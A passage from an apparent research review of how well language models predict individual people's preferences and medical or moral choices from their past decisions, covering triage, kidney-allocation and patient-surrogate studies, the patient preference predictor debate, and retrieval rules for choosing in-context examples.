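Gemma did not improve with the four extra choices. The larger models did, but both they and people remained far below what the evidence allowed. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the test to 30 rounds produced meaningful improvement. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

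Retraining helped much more. Qiu and colleagues trained small models on conversations between simulated travelers and the ideal assistant, including the assistant's wrong guesses. This raised Gemma's accuracy after five choices to 76%, compared with 61% after training on the travelers' actual choices, perhaps because perfect answers don't show a model how to choose under uncertainty. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping. A developer could therefore train a model on simulated people, then prompt it with a real medic's choices, without hundreds of answers from the medic.

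Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained simple statistical tools to read the traveler's likely preferences from the internal activity of the same Gemma models. The tools worked for the model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses, worked less well for the one trained on correct answers, and failed for the original. Altering the internal estimates also changed the trained model's recommendations to some extent. These results are stronger evidence than accuracy alone that a model is using an estimate of the person's preferences, although the preferences here were only four numbers.

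The models in these two studies are old, and newer ones may update better. *CUPID* (2025) tested how well models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, infer a user's preferences from past conversations. None scored above 60% on F1, which penalizes both wrong inferences and missed preferences. The models also tended to rely on the most recent conversations, which resembles the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in 2021.

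### Predicting only the typical choice

A model that has learned a person's preferences may still represent them too narrowly. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI agents make people's choices less distinctive (closer to what is popular) and less diverse (less varied for one person).

In the first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed. Some prompts included ten other pages the user followed, along with the user's age, gender and a summary of their posts. GPT-4o picked more popular pages than random choice would have, by 0.21 standard deviations without the personal information and 0.08 with it. However, the range of topics narrowed more with the personal information, by 0.31 rather than 0.21.

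The second study gives mixed evidence on whether agents make choices less distinctive. In it, 348 people chose movies, books and podcasts, and an agent chose from the same lists using a summary of each person's ChatGPT history. The agent's selections were more unusual than the person's own, by 0.74 standard deviations, but less varied on one of two measures, by 0.18.

Matz and colleagues then gave some agents the person's actual picks, which is closer to prompting a model with past choices. They removed each person's picks from the lists, so the agents could not repeat them. The agents given these picks made less distinctive and less varied selections than agents that had only the general summary. But they preserved differences between people better, so participants with unusual tastes tended to get more unusual selections.

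A similar narrowing could go unnoticed in triage. If a medic treats the worst injuries first in eight out of ten cases, a model that always predicts this choice is right 80% of the time, even if the two exceptions it misses distinguish this medic from others. Comparing how often the model predicts an exception with how often the medic makes one would reveal the problem.

### Checking what a model has copied

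A developer can test for most of these shortcuts using answers the medic has already given. The easiest check is to present every held-out case twice, swapping the options the second time. A model that always answers A will score exactly 50% across the two versions, however well it did on the first. If the model's chosen patient often changes with the order, its accuracy in a single order is weak evidence that it follows the medic's preferences.

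The developer should also balance the letters in the examples, so that the medic's choice is A about half the time. Balancing the kinds of decision is harder. If the medic treated the worst injuries first in 16 of 20 cases, a prompt with two such choices and two exceptions makes the exceptions look more common than they were. It's better to try both a balanced set and a representative one and compare the predictions. Each version also needs several draws of examples, because Ahmad and colleagues found that accuracy with a single example varied by as much as 18 points depending on which example they drew.

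Replacing the medic's choices with another medic's shows whether the examples convey anything personal. *PRIME* (2025) did this with users of an online debate forum, replacing each user's history with that of someone more or less similar, and every measure of performance fell. *APeB* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the item a shopper bought, also found that a shopper's own history worked better than shuffled or altered ones. In triage, this test is most informative on cases where the two medics disagree, because if they agree on 80% of cases, a model that perfectly copies the wrong medic still scores 80%.

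The developer can also keep the medic's scenarios and reverse the recorded choices. If the predictions stay the same, the medic's choices aren't affecting them, and the model may be using the examples only for their format.

A model could pass all these checks by copying a habit that is specific to the medic. The last check is therefore the test from the theory section, which uses new cases where the habit and the likely reason for it lead to different choices. For the hotel guest, this could be a pair of rooms in which the more expensive one is less comfortable.

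## Predicting real people's medical and moral choices

Three experiments have tested how well models predict a real person's medical or moral choices when the prompt includes that person's earlier ones. They used one physician's decisions about clinic appointments, 132 people's decisions about donated kidneys, and 12 patients' answers to dilemmas. The results range from a loss of accuracy to a large gain.

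### A physician's appointment decisions

*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) studied a routine form of triage in which a doctor has one free appointment tomorrow and two patients who want it. One might be a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, and the other a 72-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes. Doctors often disagree about which patient should get the appointment.

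GPT-4o wrote 1,800 short patient descriptions for the study, giving each patient's age, sex, conditions, test results and medications. Kohane, a physician, decided which patient should go first in 200 random pairs used as the test and another 100 used as examples. All 100 examples went into the prompt, so there was no retrieval step. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each worked through the test pairs three times without the examples and three times with them.

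Kohane measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of pairs on which the model and the physician agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table gives the average kappa without examples, then with them. The last column compares each model's three runs with one another.

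| Model | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Between the model's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.40 | 0.01 → 0.11 | −0.14 → 0.19 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.06 → −0.02 | 0.26 → 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.22 → 0.04 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.09 → −0.16 |

If the model and the physician each pick the first patient about half the time, *pₑ* is 0.5. Under that assumption, GPT-4o's agreement with the physician rose from about 59% of pairs to 63%, while Gemini's fell from about 62% to 57% and Claude's from about 59% to 53%. Kohane writes that all three models improved on the hard pairs, but in the paper's tables only GPT-4o did.

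These changes may be noise. GPT-4o's average kappa rose by only 0.09 with examples, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.17 without examples and 0.12 with them. With three runs per condition, none of the three overall changes reaches two standard errors.

The last column shows that GPT-4o without examples agreed with itself less often than chance would predict, as did Claude with examples. This is a more basic problem, because a model that can't reproduce its own answers is unlikely to reproduce a physician's. The procedure may partly explain it. Kohane uploaded files to the public chat websites and asked for all 200 decisions in one conversation, so a model could easily have lost its place in the list.

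The prompt also instructed the models to "augment your own expert triaging" with the decisions of "other experts", not to decide as this physician would, so a model that relied mostly on its own judgment was following instructions. Claude's prompt without examples also included an instruction to summarize each patient before deciding. The version with examples omitted this step, which could explain some of Claude's decline.

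Kohane ran the study in July 2024, and all three models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about what a current model would do with 100 examples.

#### When eye pain comes first

A smaller test had clearer answers. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of patients in three groups. The mildest group had well-controlled conditions such as high blood pressure. The middle group had serious illnesses that don't usually shorten life in the near term, such as uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. The most serious group had illnesses that greatly shorten life, such as heart failure. The physician's rule was to see the patient from the more serious group first.

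Claude followed this rule perfectly on 20 test pairs without any examples, so the 81 example pairs could not improve its score. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.83 with the examples, and Gemini's from 0.41 to 0.44.

Kohane then changed the rule so that anyone with eye pain went first, even ahead of a patient with heart failure. The new rule represents a decision-maker with unusual priorities. With examples, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.25 to 0.17 and Gemini's rose from 0.01 to 0.08. Claude's stayed at 0.31, and its answers were identical in every run.

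Claude probably kept applying the ordinary medical order. If so, a kappa of 0.31 means the new rule reversed about 7 of the 20 correct answers and Claude got all 7 wrong, even with the examples in its prompt. This fits the earlier finding that it is hard to overcome a model's own leanings with examples. But 20 pairs is a small test, and a model told to use its own expertise could reasonably reject such an odd rule.

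#### Stated principles

Kohane also replaced the examples with an instruction to pick the patient who stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by health. GPT-4o's agreement with the physician fell to 0.09 and Claude's to 0.02. Kohane concludes that examples work better than abstract principles. However, the physician had not been deciding by this principle, and a one-day delay hardly changes anyone's life expectancy. The test shows that the wrong principle doesn't help, but it didn't measure how well a principle the physician actually used would work.

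This test also exposes a weakness in the score that Kohane proposes for comparing models, the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (*C*after − *C*before) + λ(*P*after − *P*before)

*C* is agreement with the physician, *P* is agreement between the model's own runs, and λ, which Kohane set to 1, is the weight on consistency. GPT-4o earned the highest score in the study, 1.07, under the life-years instruction because its three runs matched perfectly, even though its agreement with the physician had dropped by almost half. A developer who relied on this index could choose a model that consistently ignores the target person.

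Asking the models for their reasons did not help much either. One pair of patients was a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o chose the cancer patient and Gemini chose the patient with Alzheimer's. Both justified their choice by favoring the worst-off, a principle they picked from a list Kohane supplied after they had decided. If one principle can justify both choices, citing it reveals little about how a model decided.

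### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson and colleagues ran a much larger test of individual prediction, using existing data from 132 people. Each person had answered 40 questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, number of child dependents, and how much they drank before their diagnosis. These details were random, so everyone answered a different set of questions.

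For each person, the prompt contained 20 of their choices, and the model had to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. Dickerson and colleagues also fitted two simple statistical models to the same 20 choices: a decision tree, which sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a small neural network. In a second version of the task, people could also choose to flip a coin.

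| Model | Two options: no examples → 20 examples | With a coin flip: no examples → 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% → 57.5% | 45.9% → 48.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% → 64.2% | 47.2% → 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% → 57.2% | 47.5% → 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% → 51.0% | 40.6% → 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% → 58.0% | 44.5% → 47.2% |
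| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% → 54.4% | 48.2% → 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% → 61.0% | 46.6% → 47.4% |
| Decision tree | 76.6% with examples | 71.1% with examples |
| Small neural network | 82.4% with examples | 76.1% with examples |

With two options, the language models averaged 58.6% without examples and 58.4% with them. Four improved and four got worse. Each figure is based on about 2,640 predictions, so chance probably doesn't explain the largest changes, a gain of 5.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a loss of 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3. In the coin-flip version, six models improved and the average gain was 1.3 points.

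The neural network's 82.4% shows that 20 choices contained plenty of information about each person that the language models failed to use. There can't have been much more to extract, since people are inconsistent on questions like these.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the network received each question as a handful of numbers and had no prior bias about drinking or children, while a language model has to work from text and brings biases of its own. But the network could not process a triage scenario written in ordinary English, or use a detail that nobody had turned into a number. Still, if a developer can reduce a medic's decisions to a few measured features, fitting a simple model to them seems likely to work better than putting them in a prompt.

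#### Shared preferences and personal ones

Another experiment by Dickerson and colleagues helps explain the failure. They retrained four open-weight language models on a pool of 30 choices from each person, with nothing to indicate who had made each choice. They then tested the models on each person's last ten choices. Accuracy with two options rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A decision tree trained on the same pool reached 77.6%.

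A model trained this way can learn only what the 132 people had in common. Yet all of these retrained models scored higher than the best language model prompted with 20 of the person's own choices, which reached 64.2%. The test questions were not exactly the same, but the gap is large. It suggests that the prompted models failed to capture even the preferences that most people in the group shared.

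A small neural network scored 76.6% when trained on everyone's choices and 82.4% when fitted to each person separately. Fitting to the individual therefore added roughly six points, while shared preferences accounted for most of the improvement over guessing. So a model that predicts a medic's choices 75% of the time may have learned only what medics in general do.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions that offered two treatments with different survival prospects, health limitations and costs, and GPT-4 predicted 20 held-out choices. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues put the accuracy of such predictions at about 70%, but that figure is for average choices in data where patients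 had very similar preferences. They consider it an open question whether a model can also capture the differences between patients.

In the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues tested whether reordering the questions, swapping the two patients or removing the memory of earlier answers changed the models' preferences in 14 fixed scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose preferences never changed, and the only one to gain substantially from the examples. Perhaps a model has to be fairly stable before a person's choices can move it in a consistent direction, but a single model is weak evidence for this.

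### Patients and their surrogates

Thiha and colleagues (2026) report a far better result from a study of 12 pairs, each made up of a patient and a surrogate, the person who makes medical decisions if the patient no longer can. They predicted the patients' answers from their choices in a set of dilemmas and their reasons for those choices. These predictions were 81.7% accurate, compared with 55.0% for unaided surrogates. Predictions based only on the patients' ratings of their own values were 15 percentage points less accurate.

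The sample is very small. The percentages would fit a total of 60 predictions, or five per patient, with 49 correct using the choices and reasons, 40 using ratings alone and 33 by the surrogates. In that case, the 15-point gain is nine more correct predictions, and two unusually predictable patients could account for all of them. Even if the predictions were independent, the margin of error around 81.7% would be about ten points either way. Predictions for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, so the real uncertainty is greater.

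The advantage over the surrogates is harder to dismiss, because it would be 16 answers out of 60. But the surrogates had to rely on what they remembered or guessed about the patient, while the system had the patient's own answers to similar questions. A surrogate who had read those answers first might have done much better. Comparing the system with surrogates who had read them would be more useful to a hospital, which could give the family the answers.

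A related system scored higher, but on an easier measure. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built an agent for advance care planning, in which people set out the care they would want if they could no longer decide. They report 86.7% agreement between participants and the agent, which is not the same as accuracy in predicting held-out choices. In a close case, a person might find either option acceptable and agree with whichever one the agent suggests, particularly if it comes with a sensible explanation. To test prediction, researchers need to record the person's answer before showing them the model's.

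### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that the patients explained their choices, while the physician and the kidney respondents supplied only choices. The reasons may well account for the better result, but the comparison with value ratings added choices and reasons together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

All three studies used elicited choices, which people made because researchers asked them to. Incidental choices, which people make in the course of their lives, are harder to use because nobody designed them to reveal anything. But elicited choices can also be uninformative. The kidney questions combined three features at random, so one patient is better on all three about a quarter of the time (ignoring ties), and most people will choose that patient. Dilemmas, by contrast, are designed so that considerations conflict.

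This can't be the main reason for the poor results in the kidney study, because the neural network learned a great deal from the same random questions. It could matter more in Kohane's study, where nobody fitted a simple model to the physician's 100 choices. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the language models failed to find a pattern or the choices contained no detectable pattern.

Newer models probably also explain some of the difference. Kohane's models date from 2024, while a study published in 2026 could use much better ones. The kidney study's results only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its stronger models, gained the most, but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length before answering, gained only one point.

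The three studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether a model predicts people's decisions best from their past choices, their reasons or both. Researchers could answer this with one experiment that uses the same people and choices throughout, and gives a current model the choices alone, the reasons alone or both. They would also fit a simple statistical model to the choices, as Dickerson and colleagues did, to find out how predictable the choices are.

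### The dispute over patient preference predictors

Bioethicists have debated a closely related method for years. When a patient can't make decisions and has left no instructions, a surrogate usually tries to choose as the patient would have. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what demographically similar people want. Critics objected that relying on statistics about other people doesn't respect the patient's own values.

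*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed a version called the P4 to answer that objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned, or further trained, on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts or answers to hypothetical treatment questions. Much of the dispute is about the evidence itself, so it also applies to prompting.

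#### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a system's predictions must be accurate and based on evidence about the particular patient. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence, the family and doctors would do better to read it themselves. If the records don't, the model will fall back on patterns from its general training and produce an answer that only looks personal.

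Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralyzed if she survived. Suppose a month earlier she had written to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed and dependent on a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious, which is context that fine-tuning discards.

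In a harder version, Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she confided doubts to a friend while telling her family what they expected to hear. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the older view because it appears most often. A prompt that included dates and context could partly avoid this problem, but only if the retrieval step found the conversation with the friend.

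Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's records by embedding similarity and show the family her actual words, with dates and source links, in separate lists for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide.

The argument that prediction is either unnecessary or unhelpful is persuasive when one statement answers the question, but evidence is often partial. A relative could read all 20 of a person's choices in the kidney study and still struggle to say how that person weighs age against drinking. The small neural network combined those choices and predicted new ones with 82% accuracy.

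Marchegiani anticipates something like this in a note about patients who answer hypothetical treatment questions. She argues that a predictive model would only make their answers less transparent, and that they could spend the time writing an advance directive, a document that records their wishes for future care. She accepts that accuracy is an empirical question, but would want a predictor to beat her retriever by a significant margin before giving up transparency. That is a reasonable demand. In simple cases, a decision tree might satisfy both sides, since people can read it.

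Her warning applies much better to the language models in the kidney study. Most predicted a person's choices about as accurately without examples of that person's past choices as with them, so their answers would have looked personal even though the examples added almost nothing.

The retriever's output also involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, "My faith is a big part of who I am" appears among the statements that favor continued treatment, and Alice's registration as an organ donor among those against it. Neither statement is about life support, so someone or something has inferred what each implies, and a worried family may take the sorting as seriously as they would a prediction.

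#### The defenders' reply

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the P4 against its published critics. They finished the paper before Marchegiani's appeared and don't discuss hers, but several of their replies apply to her argument.

Earp and colleagues mainly argue that critics should compare the system with current practice. Surrogates often guess wrong, many find the responsibility distressing, and some patients have no surrogate. Earp and colleagues cite a prototype by Starke and colleagues that predicted patients' preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Two of those developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticized the P4. The prototype used machine-learning methods other than language models, so it supports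 the general idea of predicting preferences more than the use of a language model to do so.

They also doubt that advance directives can fill the gap. Decades of campaigns have persuaded relatively few people to write one, and a review they cite found no evidence that advance care planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. This weakens Marchegiani's suggestion that patients should spend their time on a directive, but not the case for her retriever, which is meant for patients who never wrote one.

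Both sides misuse a statistic from a study by Park and colleagues, in which models prompted with interviews of 1,052 people answered survey questions on their behalf. Marchegiani describes the result as 84% accuracy, and Earp and colleagues suggest that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But Earp and colleagues explain elsewhere in their paper that the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If people repeat about 82% of their answers, as in the survey by Toubia and colleagues, the model would match about 70% of their answers. That is roughly the prototype's accuracy, and not clearly better than a surrogate's.

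Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor doesn't have to understand why a patient wants something. For example, knowing that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery is useful even if nobody knows why he would refuse. They add that a model can give reasons for people to check. In their example, the system cites an email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

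This example supports much of Marchegiani's argument, because the persuasive force comes from the email. She also argues that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular email. A prompted model is easier to check because the past choices are in the prompt. A reviewer can read them and check whether the one the model cites exists, but still can't be sure that it caused the answer.

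Another objection, raised in Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, is that surrogates and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow a good predictor, which would leave them less room to consider what is best for the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the system and would keep responsibility for the decision. They also think that disagreeing with the prediction could lead relatives to notice when their own wishes are influencing them.

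#### Choices and deeper values

Earp and colleagues want to predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which isn't always the patient's actual choice. For example, a patient might have always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues would not want the system to refuse intravenous medication on this patient's behalf, because the fear conflicts with the patient's deeper values.

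This makes the system much harder to test. The held-out choices include some that the person made out of fear. A system that copied the patient perfectly would refuse the medication and be scored as correct, while the system that Earp and colleagues want would be scored as wrong. To build their system, someone has to decide which choices were lapses, which can't be determined from the choices alone. The same problem arises with the medic who underestimates strangers' injuries.

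NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a more cautious system now in development in Singapore. It presents people with scenarios, tracks how they weigh concerns such as longevity, comfort and independence, and points out tensions and inconsistencies in their answers. Because the person can still be consulted at that stage, they could explain that they refused a treatment only because it involved needles. A medic could also clarify their choices this way before deployment.

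#### Near-identical cases

Suppose a medic's case bank contains a decision about a wounded gunman and a bystander, and the new scenario is almost the same. A similarity search will find the old case, and the model will probably repeat the medic's answer. By Marchegiani's argument, the model adds nothing. The software could instead have shown the old decision, with its date and circumstances, and let someone check whether the small differences matter.

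Her argument also suggests a better way to test these systems. A model can score well just because many held-out choices are nearly identical to past cases in the bank. Researchers should therefore compare it with a rule that copies the medic's answer from the most similar past case. They should also report accuracy separately for scenarios with no close match, since those are where a developer needs a model. Kohane told the models to generalize from the expert's decisions rather than look for identical matches, but they may not have followed that instruction.

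Her warning about false confidence applies when the bank contains no similar case. The software could report how similar the best match was, so users know when the answer rests on little evidence. But similarity is an imperfect guide, as the earlier example of the two crashes shows.

Earp and colleagues argue that a near-identical case can be misleading. For the patient who fears needles, the closest match is an earlier refusal of an injection, and a model that copies it will refuse again. More distant cases could be more useful. If the patient accepted surgery, took unpleasant pills and traveled a long way for treatment, the refusals seem to come from a fear of needles rather than a wish to avoid treatment. A retrieval rule for this purpose would prioritize relevance over similarity and draw on varied situations.

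Marchegiani's alternative also requires a person to read the evidence. A patient's family can weigh two lists of quotations, but in the unsupervised systems that DARPA first planned, the retrieved cases would go only to the model.

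## Comparing rules for choosing examples

A developer can choose the most similar cases from a medic's record, the most relevant ones or a varied set. The worked example with six past choices showed that these rules can lead to opposite predictions. To measure the rule's effect, an experiment has to change only the rule and keep the person, the model and the number of examples the same. Few experiments with real people do this, so much of the evidence comes from groups or from tasks with correct answers.

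### From nearest neighbors to a person's own opinions

In 2022, Liu and colleagues showed that in-context learning can work much better when software picks examples separately for each question. Their method picks the examples closest to the question in embedding space, and researchers still use it as the baseline for newer rules.

The same year, Rubin and colleagues trained a retriever instead of relying on a general-purpose embedding. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests a version of it. The software gives a small language model a candidate example followed by a question with a known answer, and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. Training then moves the question's embedding toward the examples that make the answer most probable and away from the others. In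 principle, such a retriever could learn to match two cases about blame even if one involves a shooting and the other a fire.

One medic would supply very little data for training a retriever. If each of 30 choices serves as an example for the other 29, there are 870 training pairs but only 30 answers. The smallest training set in that study had 600 examples. A developer could instead train the retriever on many medics' records, but it would then learn which cases help predict medics' choices in general.

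Later methods use the language model itself to evaluate examples. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* describes a method that picks the examples that leave the model least uncertain about its answer. This rule makes sense for exam questions if confident answers tend to be correct. When the examples are a medic's past choices, the model might be most confident when given those that match its own leanings, so the rule could leave out the medic's exceptions.

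In 2023, Hwang and colleagues used survey respondents' past opinions to predict their answers to new questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that past opinions can make predictions better than demographics and ideology alone allow.

### SPICA: agreement and strength of preference

Similarity search retrieves the same cases no matter whom the model is meant to represent. In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) designed a rule that accounts for the preferences of the group being represented. They wanted a chatbot's replies to suit four groups of Americans: Democrats and Republicans, each divided by whether they regularly take part in religious activities.

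Their bank contained 360 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talk to chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects. For each conversation, a model wrote five kinds of reply: a polite refusal, a brief factual answer, a detailed factual answer, a survey of different perspectives, and an answer that takes a stance. Members of each group rated each reply's appropriateness from 1 to 5.

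Chen and colleagues compute two measures from these ratings. Stability is high when members of the group agree about a case, and contrast is high when they care which reply the chatbot gives. Let *rₚ*(*x*, *y*) be person *p*'s rating of reply *y* in scenario *x*, with *n* people and *m* replies. Then

stability(*x*) = −(1/*m*) Σᵧ (1/*n*) Σₚ (*rₚ*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*, *y*))²

contrast(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₚ (1/*m*) Σᵧ (*rₚ*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄ₚ*(*x*))²

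Here *r̄*(*x*, *y*) is the group's average rating of one reply, and *r̄ₚ*(*x*) is one person's average rating across all the replies. Stability is based on the variance in different people's ratings of the same reply, while contrast is based on the variance in one person's ratings of different replies. The minus sign makes stability highest, at zero, when everyone agrees.

Suppose two people rate a refusal and an answer that takes a stance.

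| Person A's ratings | Person B's ratings | Stability | Contrast | What the ratings mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 0 | 4 | They agree and care strongly |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | They agree but are indifferent |
| 1 and 5 | 5 and 1 | −4 | 4 | They care strongly but disagree |

The rule favors cases like the one in the top row, because they show a preference that the group shares and considers important.

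#### Fitting the weights

SPICA combines the two measures with similarity in a weighted sum:

*D*(*q*, *x*) = *w*₁ · sim(*q*, *x*) + *w*₂ · stability(*x*) + *w*₃ · contrast(*x*) + *c*

*D* predicts how much the ratings in stored scenario *x* differ from those in new scenario *q*, so the software retrieves the scenarios with the lowest *D*. A helpful measure therefore gets a negative weight.

To fit the weights, the researchers used another 150 conversations that group members had already rated. They measured the actual mismatch between each new conversation and the stored ones as

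*L* = √( Σᵧ (*r*(*q*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*))² )

and used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted it, separately for each group. For the nonreligious groups, similarity sometimes got a positive weight, meaning that more similar conversations tended to be worse examples.

Under similarity search, the average mismatch was 1.60 for replies from both GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The fitted weights lowered it to 1.42 for GPT-4o and 1.44 for Llama 3 8B. This comparison changes only the retrieval rule, but Chen and colleagues measured the improvement on the same 150 conversations they had used to fit the weights. The ratings were also sparse. They recruited 544 people to rate 15 conversations each, which works out to two people per group for each conversation and model, so the measure of agreement within a group is very noisy.

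The last weakness is that stability can reduce the mismatch without finding a better match. If we compare randomly chosen members' ratings of one reply in two scenarios, then on average

squared difference = (difference between the group averages)² + variance in *q* + variance in *x*

Choosing a stored scenario with little disagreement lowers the final term, even if the group's average preference in that scenario is no closer to its preference in the new one. This may explain some of the improvement.

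#### Did people prefer the replies?

Chen and colleagues then had 120 new people rate replies to 75 held-out conversations. A third of them took part in a separate test with pooled preferences, which left about ten people per group for each model. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated the aligned replies than the same model's ordinary replies, first with similarity search and then with SPICA.

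| Group | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.113 → +0.100 | −0.067 → −0.113 |
| Nonreligious Democrats | +0.127 → +0.047 | −0.044 → +0.133 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.074 → +0.089 | −0.033 → +0.047 |
| Nonreligious Republicans | −0.111 → +0.052 | −0.059 → −0.037 |
| All four groups | +0.019 → +0.072 | −0.051 → +0.005 |

With GPT-4o, SPICA scored 0.053 points higher overall than similarity search on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarity search helped both Democratic groups, but both Republican groups preferred the ordinary replies, even though their examples reflected their own group's ratings. With SPICA, all four groups preferred the aligned replies. Compared with similarity search, SPICA raised each Republican group's score by about 0.16 points and slightly lowered the Democratic groups' scores.

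Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing examples by group norms can make the benefits more equal, but the evidence is thin. The gain was significant only for nonreligious Republicans (*p* = 0.044), and among several groups and conditions, one result that close to the threshold could easily be chance. The pattern did not carry over to the other model, Llama, with which nonreligious Democrats gained the most and religious Democrats did worse.

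The retrieval rule may not be responsible for the gain, because the prompts differed too. The similarity prompt showed only the highest-rated reply for each example, while the best SPICA prompt showed both a highly rated and a poorly rated one. An earlier test with 240 raters used SPICA's retrieval throughout and changed only the prompt. With GPT-4o, replies scored 0.10 points above the ordinary replies when the prompt showed both kinds, and 0.04 points below when it showed only the good ones. That difference of 0.14 is larger than the gain of 0.053. This may be the more useful finding for a developer working with a medic's choices, since it supports including the rejected option.

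SPICA's measures also added nothing when the researchers aligned the model with all four groups pooled together. With GPT-4o, similarity search scored 0.070 points above the ordinary replies, while the best SPICA prompt from the main test scored 0.052 points above them. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a mixed group has few shared norms for the measures to detect.

#### Applying the measures to one medic

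Contrast can be calculated from one person's ratings. If a medic rates treating the gunman at 1 and treating the bystander at 5, the contrast is 4. If the same medic rates the two drivers in the icy-road crash at 4 and 3, the contrast is only 0.25. The rule would favor the shooting, where the medic cared much more about the decision.

However, the medic would have to rate both options, because a choice alone doesn't show how strongly the medic preferred it. If the chosen option counts as 1 and the rejected one as 0, every case with two options has the same contrast of 0.25. The ratings would add a little time to each question.

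A high-contrast case can also be uninformative. Any medic would rate saving a dying passenger far above bandaging another passenger's wrist, so that rating reveals little about a particular medic. Close calls have low contrast, but they can reveal the most about a medic's weights, as explained in the theory section. Contrast would therefore work better alongside attribute relevance, so that the rule picks cases where the medic felt strongly about blame or loyalty.

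Stability is harder to adapt because it compares different people's ratings. For one medic, the equivalent is agreement between the same person's answers on different occasions:

stability(*x*) = −(1/*m*) Σᵧ (1/*T*) Σₜ (*rₜ*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*, *y*))²

where *rₜ* is the rating on occasion *t* and *T* is the number of occasions. If the medic rates treating the gunman at 1, 2 and 1 in three sessions, that option contributes a variance of 0.22. Ratings of 1, 5 and 3 contribute 2.67, a sign that the example is unreliable. As with any repeated question, this takes time that the medic could have spent on new cases.

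Agreement among several medics should count against an example, because a choice that every medic would make does not distinguish this medic from the others. A developer who measured stability by such agreement to save time would therefore favor the wrong cases.

### Word-based and embedding-based retrieval for real people

Jia and colleagues compared two retrieval rules for predicting individuals' answers, using a long-running panel survey of Dutch households. They gave a model information about a person from before 2023 and had it predict that person's later answers. In the first task, the model used answers to one-off surveys to predict answers to recurring surveys on subjects such as health, work and politics. The second task did the reverse. Each task had 500 people.

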